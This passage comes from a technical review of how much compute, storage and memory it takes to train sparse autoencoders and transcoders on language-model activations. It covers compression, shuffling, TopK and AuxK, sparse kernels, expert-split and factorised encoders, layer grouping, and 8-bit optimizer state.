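The size of the model probably explains much of the difference. Kimi K2 does so much computation per token that each of Goodfire's GPUs produced only about 25 megabytes of activations per second before compression. An H100 running Gemma 2 2B at 50% utilisation would process about 96,000 tokens per second, producing 440 megabytes of activations per second from one layer, or 23 gigabytes per second from the MLP inputs and outputs of all 26 layers. With small models, the network or disk is therefore likely to limit collection speed. Tilde Research advises renting storage in the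 same data centre as the GPUs, which shortens delays and avoids fees for moving data out.

### Compression

Goodfire's 33 TB of activations comes to 11,000 bytes per token. Each Kimi K2 activation is a vector of 7,168 numbers, which would take 14,336 bytes at 16 bits per number, so compression saved a little under a quarter of the space.

Draye and colleagues compress much harder by rounding. Their int8 format stores each number as a whole number between −127 and 127, multiplied by a scale factor shared by all the numbers from one layer in a chunk of data. This halves the space compared with 16 bits. Zstd, a general-purpose compression program, then shrinks the result without further loss. Together, rounding and zstd reduce the space by a factor of up to 3.6, with a 12.5% reconstruction error. The library also offers LZ4, which compresses less but writes faster.

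An error of 12.5% is surprisingly large for 255 possible values. One likely reason is that a few extreme activations set the scale for all the others. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation is more than 20 times the average size at any layer, and almost all the discarded tokens are the first in their text. If the largest number in a chunk were 50 times a typical one, the typical number would be rounded to 2 or 3 on a scale that runs to 127, with an average rounding error of more than 10%. Most of the stored values would then be the same few small integers, which would also explain why zstd compresses them so well.

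Draye and colleagues do not specify how they measured the 12.5% error, which affects how much it matters. If the error vector is 12.5% as long as the activation, it accounts for only about 1.6% of the squared length, which is small compared with the 25% of the variance that their finished CLT leaves unexplained. If 12.5% is already a share of the variance, the rounding error is half as large as the CLT's own error. They do not compare CLTs trained with and without compression, so the format is worth testing on a small run first. chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, found that the arithmetic of SAE training can also be done at low precision, as long as the optimizer state is kept at higher precision.

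The totals that Draye and colleagues give for their Llama-3.2-1B run are harder to reconcile. They report that compression reduced the store for 300 million tokens from approximately 20 TB to around 4 TB. The model has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, so one 16-bit vector per layer gives

$$3 \times 10^8 \times 16 \times 1 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \approx 19.7 \text{ TB}$$

A CLT trains on two vectors per layer, which would take 39 TB, about twice the starting figure of 20 TB. The library could save only the inputs and recompute the outputs from the MLP blocks, but Draye and colleagues do not describe doing this. Storing both vectors at 8 bits would also take 19.7 TB, but the starting figure would then already include the rounding. The compressed total doesn't match the stated ratio either, because 20 TB divided by 3.6 is 5.6 TB, and reaching 4 TB would take a factor of 5. Anyone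 planning a similar run should allow about 11 TB, which is 39 TB divided by 3.6.

### Shuffling with a buffer

Tokens from the same text tend to activate the same latents. If a training batch came from one long article on tax law, the update would fit the dictionary to tax law and make it fit everything else less well. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled their data token by token and found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. They suspect a partial shuffle could work just as well.

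Fully shuffling the data is awkward when they fill many disks. Reading tokens in random order requires small reads from scattered locations, and if the data are compressed, the program has to unpack a whole chunk to read one token. The alternative is to rewrite the entire store in a new order before training starts.

Zhuo and colleagues use a buffer instead. They run Qwen3-8B-Base on a text, keep the activations of 512 randomly chosen tokens, and add them to a buffer of 163,840 tokens. For each token, the buffer holds the MLP input and output at all 36 layers. Each training step draws 8,192 tokens at random from the buffer, and the program refills it before the next draw. By the storage formula, the buffer takes up 97 gigabytes, which fits in the main memory of a typical GPU server.

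The pool mixes tokens from at least 320 texts. Each batch removes 5% of the pool, so a text that has just arrived contributes about 26 of its 512 tokens to the next batch, and half of them remain in the pool after 13 batches. Without the pool, a batch of 8,192 tokens would come from only 16 texts. Activault's reader keeps two files in memory by default. An example file in its documentation holds 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, so shuffling within memory would mix only 64 passages, unless the user shuffles the data before saving them.

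Keeping only 512 tokens from each text improves the mixing but wastes computation. If the texts were 4,096 tokens long, Zhuo and colleagues would discard seven-eighths of the activations they computed, and the forward passes would take about 230 H100-hours instead of 29. The extra computation matters less for a CLT project than for one with a narrow SAE, where the forward pass already takes the larger share of the compute. But an SAE needs only one vector per token instead of 72, so the same 97 gigabytes would hold 11.8 million tokens, enough for 2,880 complete texts of 4,096 tokens each.

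## Which designs and training methods need less computation?

Standard SAE training wastes computation in several places. Some latents stop activating, some runs are only used to find the right settings, and most of the multiplications involve a latent that is zero. Projects that cover a whole model usually train a separate SAE from scratch at every layer, although neighbouring layers have similar activations. Researchers have found ways to reduce each kind of waste, and mostly report the savings in FLOPs. Using fewer FLOPs shortens training only if the GPU stays about as busy as before.

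### Dead latents and repeated runs

With a sparsity penalty, the L0 of an SAE is known only after training, so someone who wants 50 active latents per token has to guess the penalty weight, train an SAE, and try again if the guess was wrong. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried five penalty weights and four learning rates. TopK has no penalty weight to tune because $k$ fixes L0 in advance, so a search over every combination would take four runs instead of 20. The saving is smaller for a project that wants SAEs at several levels of sparsity, since most of the runs are then useful.

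The learning rate still needs tuning, but researchers can do most of the tuning on small SAEs. The largest rate at which training converged fell as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 64 times as wide needs a rate about an eighth as high.

TopK SAEs also need fewer active latents than ReLU SAEs to reach similar reconstruction quality. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama-3.1-8B for *Llama Scope*. At the three layers where they compared activation functions, TopK SAEs with about 50 active latents reconstructed the residual stream at least as well as ReLU SAEs with about 150.

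BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of to each token. A token can have more or fewer than $k$ active latents as long as the average is $k$, so researchers still choose L0 in advance. The choice between the two seems to matter little for ordinary SAEs. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), replacing GPT-2 Large's activations with reconstructions changed its predictions by a KL divergence of 0.081 for both TopK and BatchTopK and 0.083 for JumpReLU.

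Dead latents are a separate problem. Under TopK, training adjusts a latent only when it is among the $k$ largest for some token, so a latent that never ranks that high gets no signal that could revive it. Gao and colleagues supply one with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Their program flags latents that have not activated for 10 million tokens, takes the flagged latents with the largest encoder outputs (typically 512), and trains them to predict the error that the other latents leave:

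$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error $e$. Each latent's encoder weights also start parallel to its decoder direction. In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, these two measures together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

AuxK adds about 10% to the computation when run with sparse kernels, which are GPU programs that skip the inactive latents. In a dense program, its second forward and backward pass through the decoder would add 50% or more.

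AuxK's extra 10% of computation is worthwhile if many latents would otherwise die. If a fraction $q$ of the latents is dead, the compute per living latent rises by a factor of $1/(1-q)$. That factor is 10 for the worst case in OpenAI's tests, where 90% of latents died, and 2.9 for Anthropic's widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, where 65% did. With 7% dead latents and the overhead of AuxK, it is 1.18. These factors only roughly indicate the saving because the SAEs were trained on different models and a latent may be useful before it dies.

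He et al. had few dead latents without using an auxiliary loss. They had found that some latents first activated only halfway through training when $k$ was fixed at its final value, so they used K-annealing. This method starts with 4,096 active latents per token, the length of Llama's activation vectors, and lowers the number to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. K-annealing requires no extra arithmetic in a dense program.

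How much K-annealing contributed is unclear. The paper's main text does not compare runs with and without it, and the SAEs also started with matching encoder and decoder weights, which had already helped at OpenAI. Each SAE had 32,000 or 128,000 latents, far fewer than the SAEs in which OpenAI and Anthropic found the most dead latents.

### Arithmetic on inactive latents

The dense estimate of $12md$ FLOPs per token, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector, consists of six multiplications of $2md$ FLOPs each, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

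An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and its gradients are zero. The reconstruction and the gradients for the decoder weights, the latents' strengths and the encoder weights therefore need only the $k$ active latents and take $2kd$ FLOPs each. OpenAI's SAE also needs the gradient at the encoder's input, because it subtracts a trainable offset from every activation. Gao and colleagues first add up the gradients of the whole batch and then multiply once, which makes the cost per token negligible. The encoder's forward pass stays dense, because the program has to compute every latent's output to find out which are the largest. The largest possible saving is then

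$$\frac{12md}{2md + 8kd} = \frac{6}{1 + 4k/m}$$

This ratio approaches 6 as the dictionary gets wider, which is the limit Gao and colleagues give. It is already 5.9 for an SAE with 16,384 latents, 50 of them active. The limit is 5 if we use the smaller dense count of $10md$, which leaves out the gradient at the input.

Sparse kernels reduce the computation for the SAE but not for the language model. For a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B, they lower the total, including the model's forward pass, from $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token, a factor of 3.4. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, they lower the total by less than 7%, because the forward pass accounts for most of the computation.

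The saving in time is smaller for narrow SAEs because GPUs are much slower at sparse arithmetic than at multiplying dense matrices. If sparse operations ran at a fiftieth of the dense speed, then with 16,384 latents and $k = 50$ they would take 61% as long as the encoder's forward pass, and the speed-up would fall from 5.9 to 3.7. With a million latents, the speed-up would still be 5.9, because the encoder would do 64 times as much work while the sparse operations would do the same amount as before.

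Gao and colleagues reduce the slowdown by storing the decoder so that the GPU can read each latent's direction as one continuous block. At their largest scales, a naive program could be ten times slower than theirs, though other optimisations account for part of that difference. Sparse kernels give the same result as dense arithmetic apart from rounding, so their only drawback is the work of writing and maintaining GPU code.

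### Splitting the encoder among experts

With sparse kernels, nearly all the arithmetic left in SAE training is in the encoder's forward pass. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Switch SAE, which avoids most of this arithmetic by dividing the dictionary among several small TopK SAEs called experts. A router, a small matrix with one row per expert, estimates which expert best suits each activation, and only that expert encodes and reconstructs it.

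The program multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability for that expert, so training can adjust the router too. An extra loss term encourages an even spread of activations across experts. Without it, a few experts could receive most of the activations.

With $E$ experts and $m$ latents in total, training takes

$$6\left(dE + \frac{2md}{E}\right) \text{ FLOPs per token}$$

where the first term is the router. For a small number of experts, the saving over a dense SAE of the same width is close to $E$. Mudide and colleagues put the saving at up to 128-fold for 24,576 latents and 128 experts, but this leaves out the router. By their formula the router then takes a quarter of the FLOPs, and the saving is 96-fold.

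They trained Switch SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens, and compared them with ordinary SAEs in two ways:

- **Equal compute.** Each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole ordinary SAE, so eight experts gave eight times the width for roughly the same FLOPs. The Switch SAEs had lower error than TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs at every sparsity level. In a separate scaling test, they often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.
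- **Equal width.** Between 16 and 128 experts shared 24,576 latents. These Switch SAEs needed far fewer FLOPs but did worse than the TopK SAE, though mostly better than the ReLU and Gated ones.

So the tenfold saving requires more latents in total, which take up memory and need descriptions. Some are near-duplicates because concepts can't be divided perfectly among experts. For example, a latent for French text may be useful in both an expert for law and an expert for cookery. In the equal-width Switch SAEs, between 5% and 10% of decoder directions were nearly identical to another one, compared with none in the TopK SAE.

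The loss of quality also depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. With eight experts and equal width, unexplained variance rose from 3.9% to 4.5% for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and from 21.8% to 26.7% for the MLP output at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Transcoders predict MLP outputs, so Switch designs may be less suitable for circuit tracing. Mudide and colleagues did not test transcoders, but they warn that duplicated latents could complicate the search for circuits.

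They predict a large saving in time but did not measure it. On a single GPU, splitting a batch of 8,192 tokens among 64 experts gives each expert an average of 128 tokens, and matrix multiplications that small tend to leave the GPU partly idle. They expect the method to work best on large clusters with one expert per GPU. The cluster would then have to send each activation to the GPU that holds its expert and wait for the busiest GPU to finish.

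### Building latents from shared parts

A factorised encoder keeps every latent available for every token but computes many latents from a smaller set of intermediate units. In KronSAE, by Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionary consists of groups called heads. Each head has $a$ units of one kind and $b$ of another, and every pair of units forms a latent:

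$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the units' outputs. A latent is thus active only when both of its units are. In one trained head, a unit responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual matters. Paired with a unit for regions, it formed a latent for geographical divisions.

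With $a = b = 4$, eight units produce 16 latents, so the encoder needs half as many rows. In general, the encoder shrinks to a fraction $1/a + 1/b$ of its usual size. If $a = 1$, this fraction is greater than one, so the encoder is larger than usual. Kurochkin and colleagues found that KronSAE matched TopK at this setting in the early and late layers they tested, with small changes in quality at other settings.

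Their main result is a reduction of more than 40% in encoder FLOPs with a loss of less than 1% in explained variance. They compared reconstruction quality on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 250 million training tokens and widths from 16,384 to 65,536. They count FLOPs for a forward pass with sparse decoding, where the encoder makes up nearly all of the total. In a dense training program, the encoder accounts for only 40% of the arithmetic, so the same reduction would lower the total by about 16%.

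Kurochkin and colleagues also timed complete training steps. KronSAE's speed advantage over a TopK SAE grew with the length of the activation vector, which suggests that at least some of the saving in FLOPs also shortens training. KronSAE works less well with JumpReLU than with TopK. At 32 active latents, KronSAE with JumpReLU explained 79.0% of the variance, compared with 81.3% for JumpReLU alone, while KronSAE with TopK slightly outperformed plain TopK.

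Kurochkin and colleagues aimed to make latents more interpretable and treat KronSAE's reduced computation as a side benefit. KronSAE's latents scored higher than TopK's in automated tests at most settings. The computation saved would hardly justify the research by itself, since the experiments took about 330 H100-days (7,900 H100-hours) in total. That is roughly 30 times what a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B needs for dense training on 16 billion tokens.

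### Avoiding backward passes through the language model

An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the language model's output, whereas an ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, including details that may have little effect on that output. End-to-end training takes more computation because each step has to run the language model beyond the SAE's layer and then pass the error back through those layers.

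Kaneko and colleagues measured the difference on one A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU before the H100. They implemented all the methods in one codebase and gave each the same billion tokens of text:

| Training time in hours | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| End-to-end SAEs | 8.4 | 24.8 | 50.0 |
| Sparse-to-sparse dictionaries | 3.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

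Sparse-to-sparse learning keeps much of the benefit of end-to-end training with a quarter to two-fifths of the computation. Each dictionary takes the residual stream at one layer as input and predicts it at the next. After a first pass over the data, the method fine-tunes the last layer's dictionary to preserve the model's output. It then works backwards through the layers, training each dictionary so that its prediction activates the right latents in the next dictionary. Information about the output therefore reaches the early layers through the dictionaries, without a backward pass through the language model.

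On seven of the eight models tested, these dictionaries changed the model's predictions slightly less than end-to-end SAEs did. For Gemma 2 2B, the KL divergence was 0.041 with these dictionaries, 0.046 with end-to-end SAEs, and 0.083 with an ordinary SAE. Training these dictionaries requires a second pass over the data, so it takes about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs. The second pass has to go through the layers in order, so a group with many GPUs can't train all the layers at once.

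### One dictionary for several layers

The residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) trains one SAE for each group of similar layers. The method measures the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers, using 10 million tokens, and then merges the most similar layers step by step. To choose the number of groups, it finds the largest angular distance within each group and averages these distances across groups. It uses the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2, because reconstruction got worse more quickly above that value.

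During training, each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. Every SAE trains on a billion activations, however many layers it covers. If collecting activations takes $A$ units of computation and training one SAE takes $T$, dividing $L$ layers into $G$ groups lowers the total from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$. The table shows the results for three Pythia models, with SAEs 16 times as wide as the activation vectors.

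| Model | Layers | Groups | FLOPs, one SAE per layer | FLOPs, grouped | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | $1.34 \times 10^{18}$ | $0.77 \times 10^{18}$ | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | $4.73 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.21 \times 10^{18}$ | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | $12.48 \times 10^{18}$ | $5.77 \times 10^{18}$ | 53.7% |

These savings come from the formula rather than from timings, and they may be slightly too high. Ghilardi and colleagues left the last layer out of the grouping because it needs its own SAE. If the group counts do not include that SAE, the savings are between 35% and 50%.

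Grouping raised the FVU by about 0.015 on all three models. Narrower SAEs trained at every layer with the same total compute are a fairer comparison. On Pythia-1B, these had an FVU of 0.188, compared with 0.182 for the grouped SAEs, and their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4%. Sharing SAEs between layers is therefore a slightly better use of limited compute than shrinking every SAE, and it leaves fewer latents to describe. Choosing the groups by angle instead of dividing the layers evenly made little difference, and on Pythia-160M the even division harmed the model's predictions less.

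Sharing a single SAE across all layers gave the worst results in Ghilardi and colleagues' tests. Kaneko and colleagues found a similar problem when they shared one encoder across all layers but gave each layer its own decoder. This design changed the predictions of all eight models more than any other method they compared.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

Researchers can also copy one layer's trained SAE and continue training the copy on a neighbouring layer's activations, rather than sharing one SAE between the layers. Ghilardi and colleagues report that they transferred SAEs this way in earlier work, both from earlier to later layers and from later to earlier ones. They also note that an SAE reconstructs activations less well the further it moves from its original layer.

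If training one SAE from scratch takes computation $T$ and fine-tuning it for another layer takes a fraction $f$ of that, training SAEs for $L$ layers takes $T + (L-1)fT$. For the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a fraction of one-tenth would reduce the total from $26T$ to $3.5T$. One-tenth is only an illustration, and the actual fraction probably depends on how similar the layers are. Training can take more hours even though it needs fewer FLOPs. If each layer starts from the finished SAE of the layer before, the SAEs have to be trained one after another, whereas separate SAEs can all be trained at the same time.

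An existing dictionary that works on a new model without further training saves even more computation. He et al. trained their SAEs on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the residual-stream SAEs on the version Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions, using about 4,000 chats. They saw no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. Reconstructions from one of the wider SAEs, at layer 15, raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the fine-tuned one. They attributed the smaller increase to the chats being less sensitive to errors, not to a better fit. The old latents still describe most of the activity, but fine-tuning may have added concepts for which the SAE has no latent.

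Testing an existing SAE takes much less compute than training a new one. Running Llama-3.1-8B on 50 million tokens twice, once normally and once with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations, takes about 0.9 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. Training a new SAE with 131,072 latents on a billion tokens takes about 12 H100-hours, most of it for running the language model.

The same test is worth running before using an SAE on texts longer than those it was trained on. He et al. trained SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens. Near the end of passages of 8,192 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher and the number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. He et al. expect a little fine-tuning on long texts to help.

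### Which savings add up?

| Method | Cost it reduces | Saving | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK or BatchTopK | Runs to find the penalty weight | Five runs become one in a search like OpenAI's | None in reconstruction quality |
| AuxK and matching initial weights | Dead latents | From up to 90% dead to 7%, on different models | About 10% more compute |
| K-annealing | Latents that activate late or never | Not measured separately | None in a dense program |
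| Sparse kernels | Arithmetic on inactive latents | Up to 6 times fewer FLOPs in theory; up to 10 times less time at the largest scale, with other optimisations | Custom GPU code |
| Switch SAE | Dense encoder | Often about 10 times fewer FLOPs for the same error on GPT-2 small; time not measured | More latents, some duplicated; weaker on MLP outputs |
| KronSAE | Dense encoder | Over 40% of encoder FLOPs; faster training steps | Less than 1% of explained variance |
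| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Backward passes through the language model | 62% to 75% of the time for end-to-end SAEs | 1.5 times the time for ordinary SAEs |
| Group-SAE | Separate SAEs for similar layers | 43% to 54% of total FLOPs, by formula | FVU higher by about 0.015 |
| Reuse on a fine-tuned model | All SAE training | The whole training cost | Fails at the last layer; may miss new concepts |

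Methods that reduce different parts of an SAE's computation can be combined, but their savings do not simply multiply, because the language model's forward pass still takes the same time. For a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 50 active latents per token, dense training takes 19 H100-hours per billion tokens, including the forward pass, and sparse kernels reduce this to 5.6. Dividing the dictionary among eight experts would reduce it to 3.2, but the forward pass accounts for 2.9 of those hours, so adding more experts would save almost nothing. Stopping the forward pass at the SAE's layer, or training repeatedly on stored activations as Koriagin and colleagues did, would save more.

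Grouping layers also saves a smaller share of the total computation when each SAE takes less computation to train. If sparse kernels cut the computation for training each Pythia-1B SAE to a fifth, grouping would reduce the remaining total by 34% instead of 54%. Together, the two methods would still reduce the original total almost fivefold.

Researchers have tested only a few combinations of these methods. Kurochkin and colleagues put their factorised encoder into a Switch SAE with eight experts and found that it matched the ordinary Switch SAE at most settings and beat it at some. Sparse-to-sparse learning performed worse when BatchTopK or JumpReLU replaced TopK. Group-SAE changes only which activations an SAE trains on, so it should be compatible with either encoder design. But a Switch SAE for several layers would have to divide a wider range of activations among its experts, and the extra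 errors from grouping and routing could add up.

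## How large a dictionary can be trained on one GPU?

A wide SAE can run out of memory long before the computation becomes unaffordable. Training with Adam requires four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. SAELens' tutorial *training saes*, for a popular open-source library, uses 32-bit precision, which takes four bytes per number. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 2B has 4.83 billion weights, so it needs

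$$4.83 \times 10^9 \times (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) \text{ bytes} = 77.3 \text{ GB} = 72.0 \text{ GiB}$$

Programs can use 79.2 GiB of an 80 GB H100 (a GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). The remaining 7 GiB would have to hold the language model, which takes 4.9 GiB in 16-bit precision, and the SAE's intermediate results. The job does not fit, because the encoder's outputs alone take 16 GiB at 32 bits for a batch of 4,096 tokens.

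Narrower SAEs fit easily on one GPU. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the small model Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. A 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B needs only 4.5 GiB to store four numbers per weight. Gao and colleagues split their much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, into 512 parts. To fit a wider SAE on a single GPU, researchers can keep fewer intermediate results or store numbers in fewer bits, and chanind-goodfire tested both methods.

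### Recomputing the encoder's outputs

An ordinary training program keeps the encoder's output for every token and latent until the backward pass uses it to calculate gradients. A program that uses recomputation discards these outputs and calculates them again during the backward pass. chanind-goodfire's program works through the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents, and one block's outputs take 0.5 GiB at 16 bits. It still chooses the active latents from the whole dictionary, so the training objective stays the same.

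With 524,288 latents, recomputation lowered peak memory from 44.6 to 22.9 GiB and made each step 39% slower. With 786,432 latents, memory fell from 66.8 to 34.2 GiB and steps took 31% longer.

EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes another approach, which splits each batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. This suits TopK better than BatchTopK, because splitting the batch can change which latents are active in BatchTopK. EleutherAI's library can also load the language model in 8-bit precision.

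### Which numbers can have fewer bits?

For the main comparison, chanind-goodfire trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, using 500 million tokens. The eleven training recipes differed in the numerical precision of the weights, the matrix multiplications and the optimizer state. The most sensitive test used the first token of each sequence, which was excluded from training and where Gemma's activations have about 14 times their usual norm.

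The table shows the reconstruction error on those tokens for Gemma, and the memory and time per step at a million latents with recomputation. The memory figures apparently exclude the language model.

| Recipe | Error relative to full precision | Memory, GiB | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 1 | Does not fit | – |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit state | 0.99* | – | – |
| 8-bit multiplications (three variants) | 0.98 to 1.05* | – | – |
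| 16-bit weights and state | 1.22* | 54.4 | 0.801 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 | 0.815 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.5 | 45.5 | 0.802 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.4 | 77.3 | 0.987 |
| 8-bit multiplications and integer state | 30.9 | 45.5 | 0.843 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point state | 65.7 | 45.5 | 0.761 |

\* One training run per recipe; the others average three.

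Storing the weights in 16 bits made almost no difference. A likely reason is that Adam's updates are large compared with the gaps between 16-bit numbers. The decoder directions start with a length of 0.1, so a typical weight is about 0.002. Neighbouring 16-bit values near 0.002 are roughly 0.000015 apart, while Adam's updates are often close in size to the learning rate of 0.0003.

Multiplying in 8 bits was also harmless, but it doesn't shrink the stored weights. According to PyTorch's *Quantized Training* (2026), the program converts the matrices to 8 bits just before multiplying them and produces a 16-bit result. In the million-latent test, 8-bit multiplication made each step about 5% slower.

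Most of the difference in memory comes from the optimizer state, which takes 36 GiB at 32 bits, 18 at 16 bits and 9 at 8 bits. With 4-bit state, peak memory goes up again because the library temporarily expands both averages to 32 bits at every update.

Lower precision can also speed up training. At 262,144 latents, where full precision still fits without recomputation, using 16-bit weights with 8-bit state reduced memory use from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB, and training ran 1.41 times as fast.

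### Why rounding damages the optimizer state

Adam's second average, $v$, tracks the squared gradient $g^2$ of each weight. With the settings in this study, it changes very slowly:

$$v_{\text{new}} = 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

Suppose a simple 8-bit format stores $v$ as a whole number from 0 to 255, and $v$ is currently 200. If the next gradient is zero, $v$ should fall to 199.8. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 200, and this repeats at every later step with a zero gradient. Adam divides each update by the square root of $v$, so the weight's updates stay too small. Real 8-bit formats are more elaborate, but *Clean* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the same loss of small changes.

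Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring values at random. A number $X$ between $a$ and $b$ goes up to $b$ with probability

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{X-a}{b-a}$$

Stochastic rounding turns the 199.8 in the example into 200 with 80% probability and 199 with 20% probability. The average result is 199.8, so small changes are preserved on average over many steps. In chanind-goodfire's tests, stochastic rounding reduced the error from 23.5 to 2.1 times that of full precision. It needed no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower.

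It is unclear which numbers the program rounded stochastically. The study attributes the improvement to rounding in the optimizer, which came from the torchao library. A 2025 copy of torchao's documentation limits its stochastic-rounding option to 16-bit weights. If the study used that option, the averages were still rounded to the nearest value, and the improvement could have come from the weights instead. Storing the averages in 8 bits makes some updates too small to change 16-bit weights, but stochastic rounding preserves those updates on average.

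Research on language models also suggests that training with low-precision optimizer state depends on more than the number of bits. In *BReD* (2026), training with the Shampoo optimizer and 4-bit state failed under both nearest and stochastic rounding, but succeeded with the paper's proposed rounding rule. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) instead resets the second average every 300 steps for 8-bit state and every 200 for 4-bit.

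### How much does the damage matter?

How much the first-position errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the SAE. Gao and colleagues found that replacing first-position activations with reconstructions was especially harmful to GPT-2 small's predictions at layers where these activations are very large. They suggest that later tokens rely on these activations as a default target for attention. A researcher who keeps the original activations at the first position avoids this problem.

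8-bit state did little harm on the kinds of token used in training, where chanind-goodfire found that explained variance fell from 0.815 to 0.806. Unfamiliarity alone didn't cause large errors either. On a held-out group of tokens with smaller activations than usual, every recipe's error was 0.94 to 1.24 times that of full precision. Larger activations did not always mean greater damage, though. Qwen's first-position activations were 55 times as long as usual, but 8-bit state raised the error on them only 5.6-fold.

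The damage did not show up on a standard benchmark, which trains simple classifiers, called probes, on one, two or five latents at a time and tests them on 113 tasks. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification. On Gemma, 8-bit state lowered the score by 0.0027, less than the 0.0084 difference between two runs with identical settings.

The affected tokens are a fraction of a percent of the text, so they have little effect on an average over ordinary tokens. The probes also use only the latents, so a poor reconstruction does not directly lower their scores. The benchmark did show a loss on both models with 4-bit state.

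In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found this probing test the most reliable of the quality benchmarks he examined, but it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. None of the benchmarks distinguished SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error did. Chanin also appears to have written the Goodfire study, so the two sources are not independent.

### JumpReLU needs precise thresholds

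Errors in training the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE change its L0. chanind-goodfire aimed for an L0 of 100 active latents per token and used the same sparsity settings for three recipes. L0 was 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit state, and 86 with 8-bit state and stochastic rounding. The 8-bit results were closer to the target only by accident, and the training loss did not show that precision had changed the sparsity.

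Keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds in 32 bits largely fixed this. In shorter runs, L0 was 20 in full precision, 331 with 8-bit state throughout, and 27 when only the thresholds had 32-bit state. With 8-bit state, the thresholds moved about 13 times more slowly because rounding removed much of each update. These results come from a single random seed.

The fix needs little memory because each latent has only one threshold, compared with 4,608 encoder and decoder weights. The 32-bit state for a million thresholds takes about 8 megabytes. But the user may have to turn the fix on. Hugging Face's *8-bit optimizers* describes a widely used library that, by default, keeps 32-bit state only for arrays of fewer than 4,096 numbers. Even an SAE with 16,384 latents has more thresholds than that, so the user has to change the setting.

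### A million latents on one H100

With 16-bit weights, 8-bit state and recomputation, chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on the same H100 that was running Gemma 2 2B. This became possible only after fixing a bug that had kept one large array in 32 bits in every recipe. Peak memory was 56.5 GiB, including the language model, and each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.783 seconds. At that speed, training on 500 million tokens would take

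$$\frac{5 \times 10^8}{4{,}096} \times 0.783 \text{ s} \approx 95{,}600 \text{ s} \approx 27 \text{ H100-hours}$$

The dense formula gives about 9.5 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, including Gemma's forward pass. The measured speed therefore corresponds to about 18% utilisation, not counting the repeated arithmetic.

The run lasted 200 steps, or 819,200 tokens, which is fewer tokens than the SAE has latents. It shows that an SAE of this size can be trained on one H100, but not how good the finished SAE would be.

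chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 latents. Probing scores at that width were similar to those at 32,768, but first-position reconstruction was much worse. After 455 million tokens, the error there was about 5,500 times the same SAE's error on ordinary tokens, compared with 33 times at the narrower width. Both SAEs had 8-bit state, apparently without stochastic rounding. Full precision also did worse on this measure as width increased, from 2.8 times at 32,768 latents to 17 times at 131,072. Without a full-precision SAE at 524,288 latents to compare with, it is unclear how much of the error came from 8-bit state.

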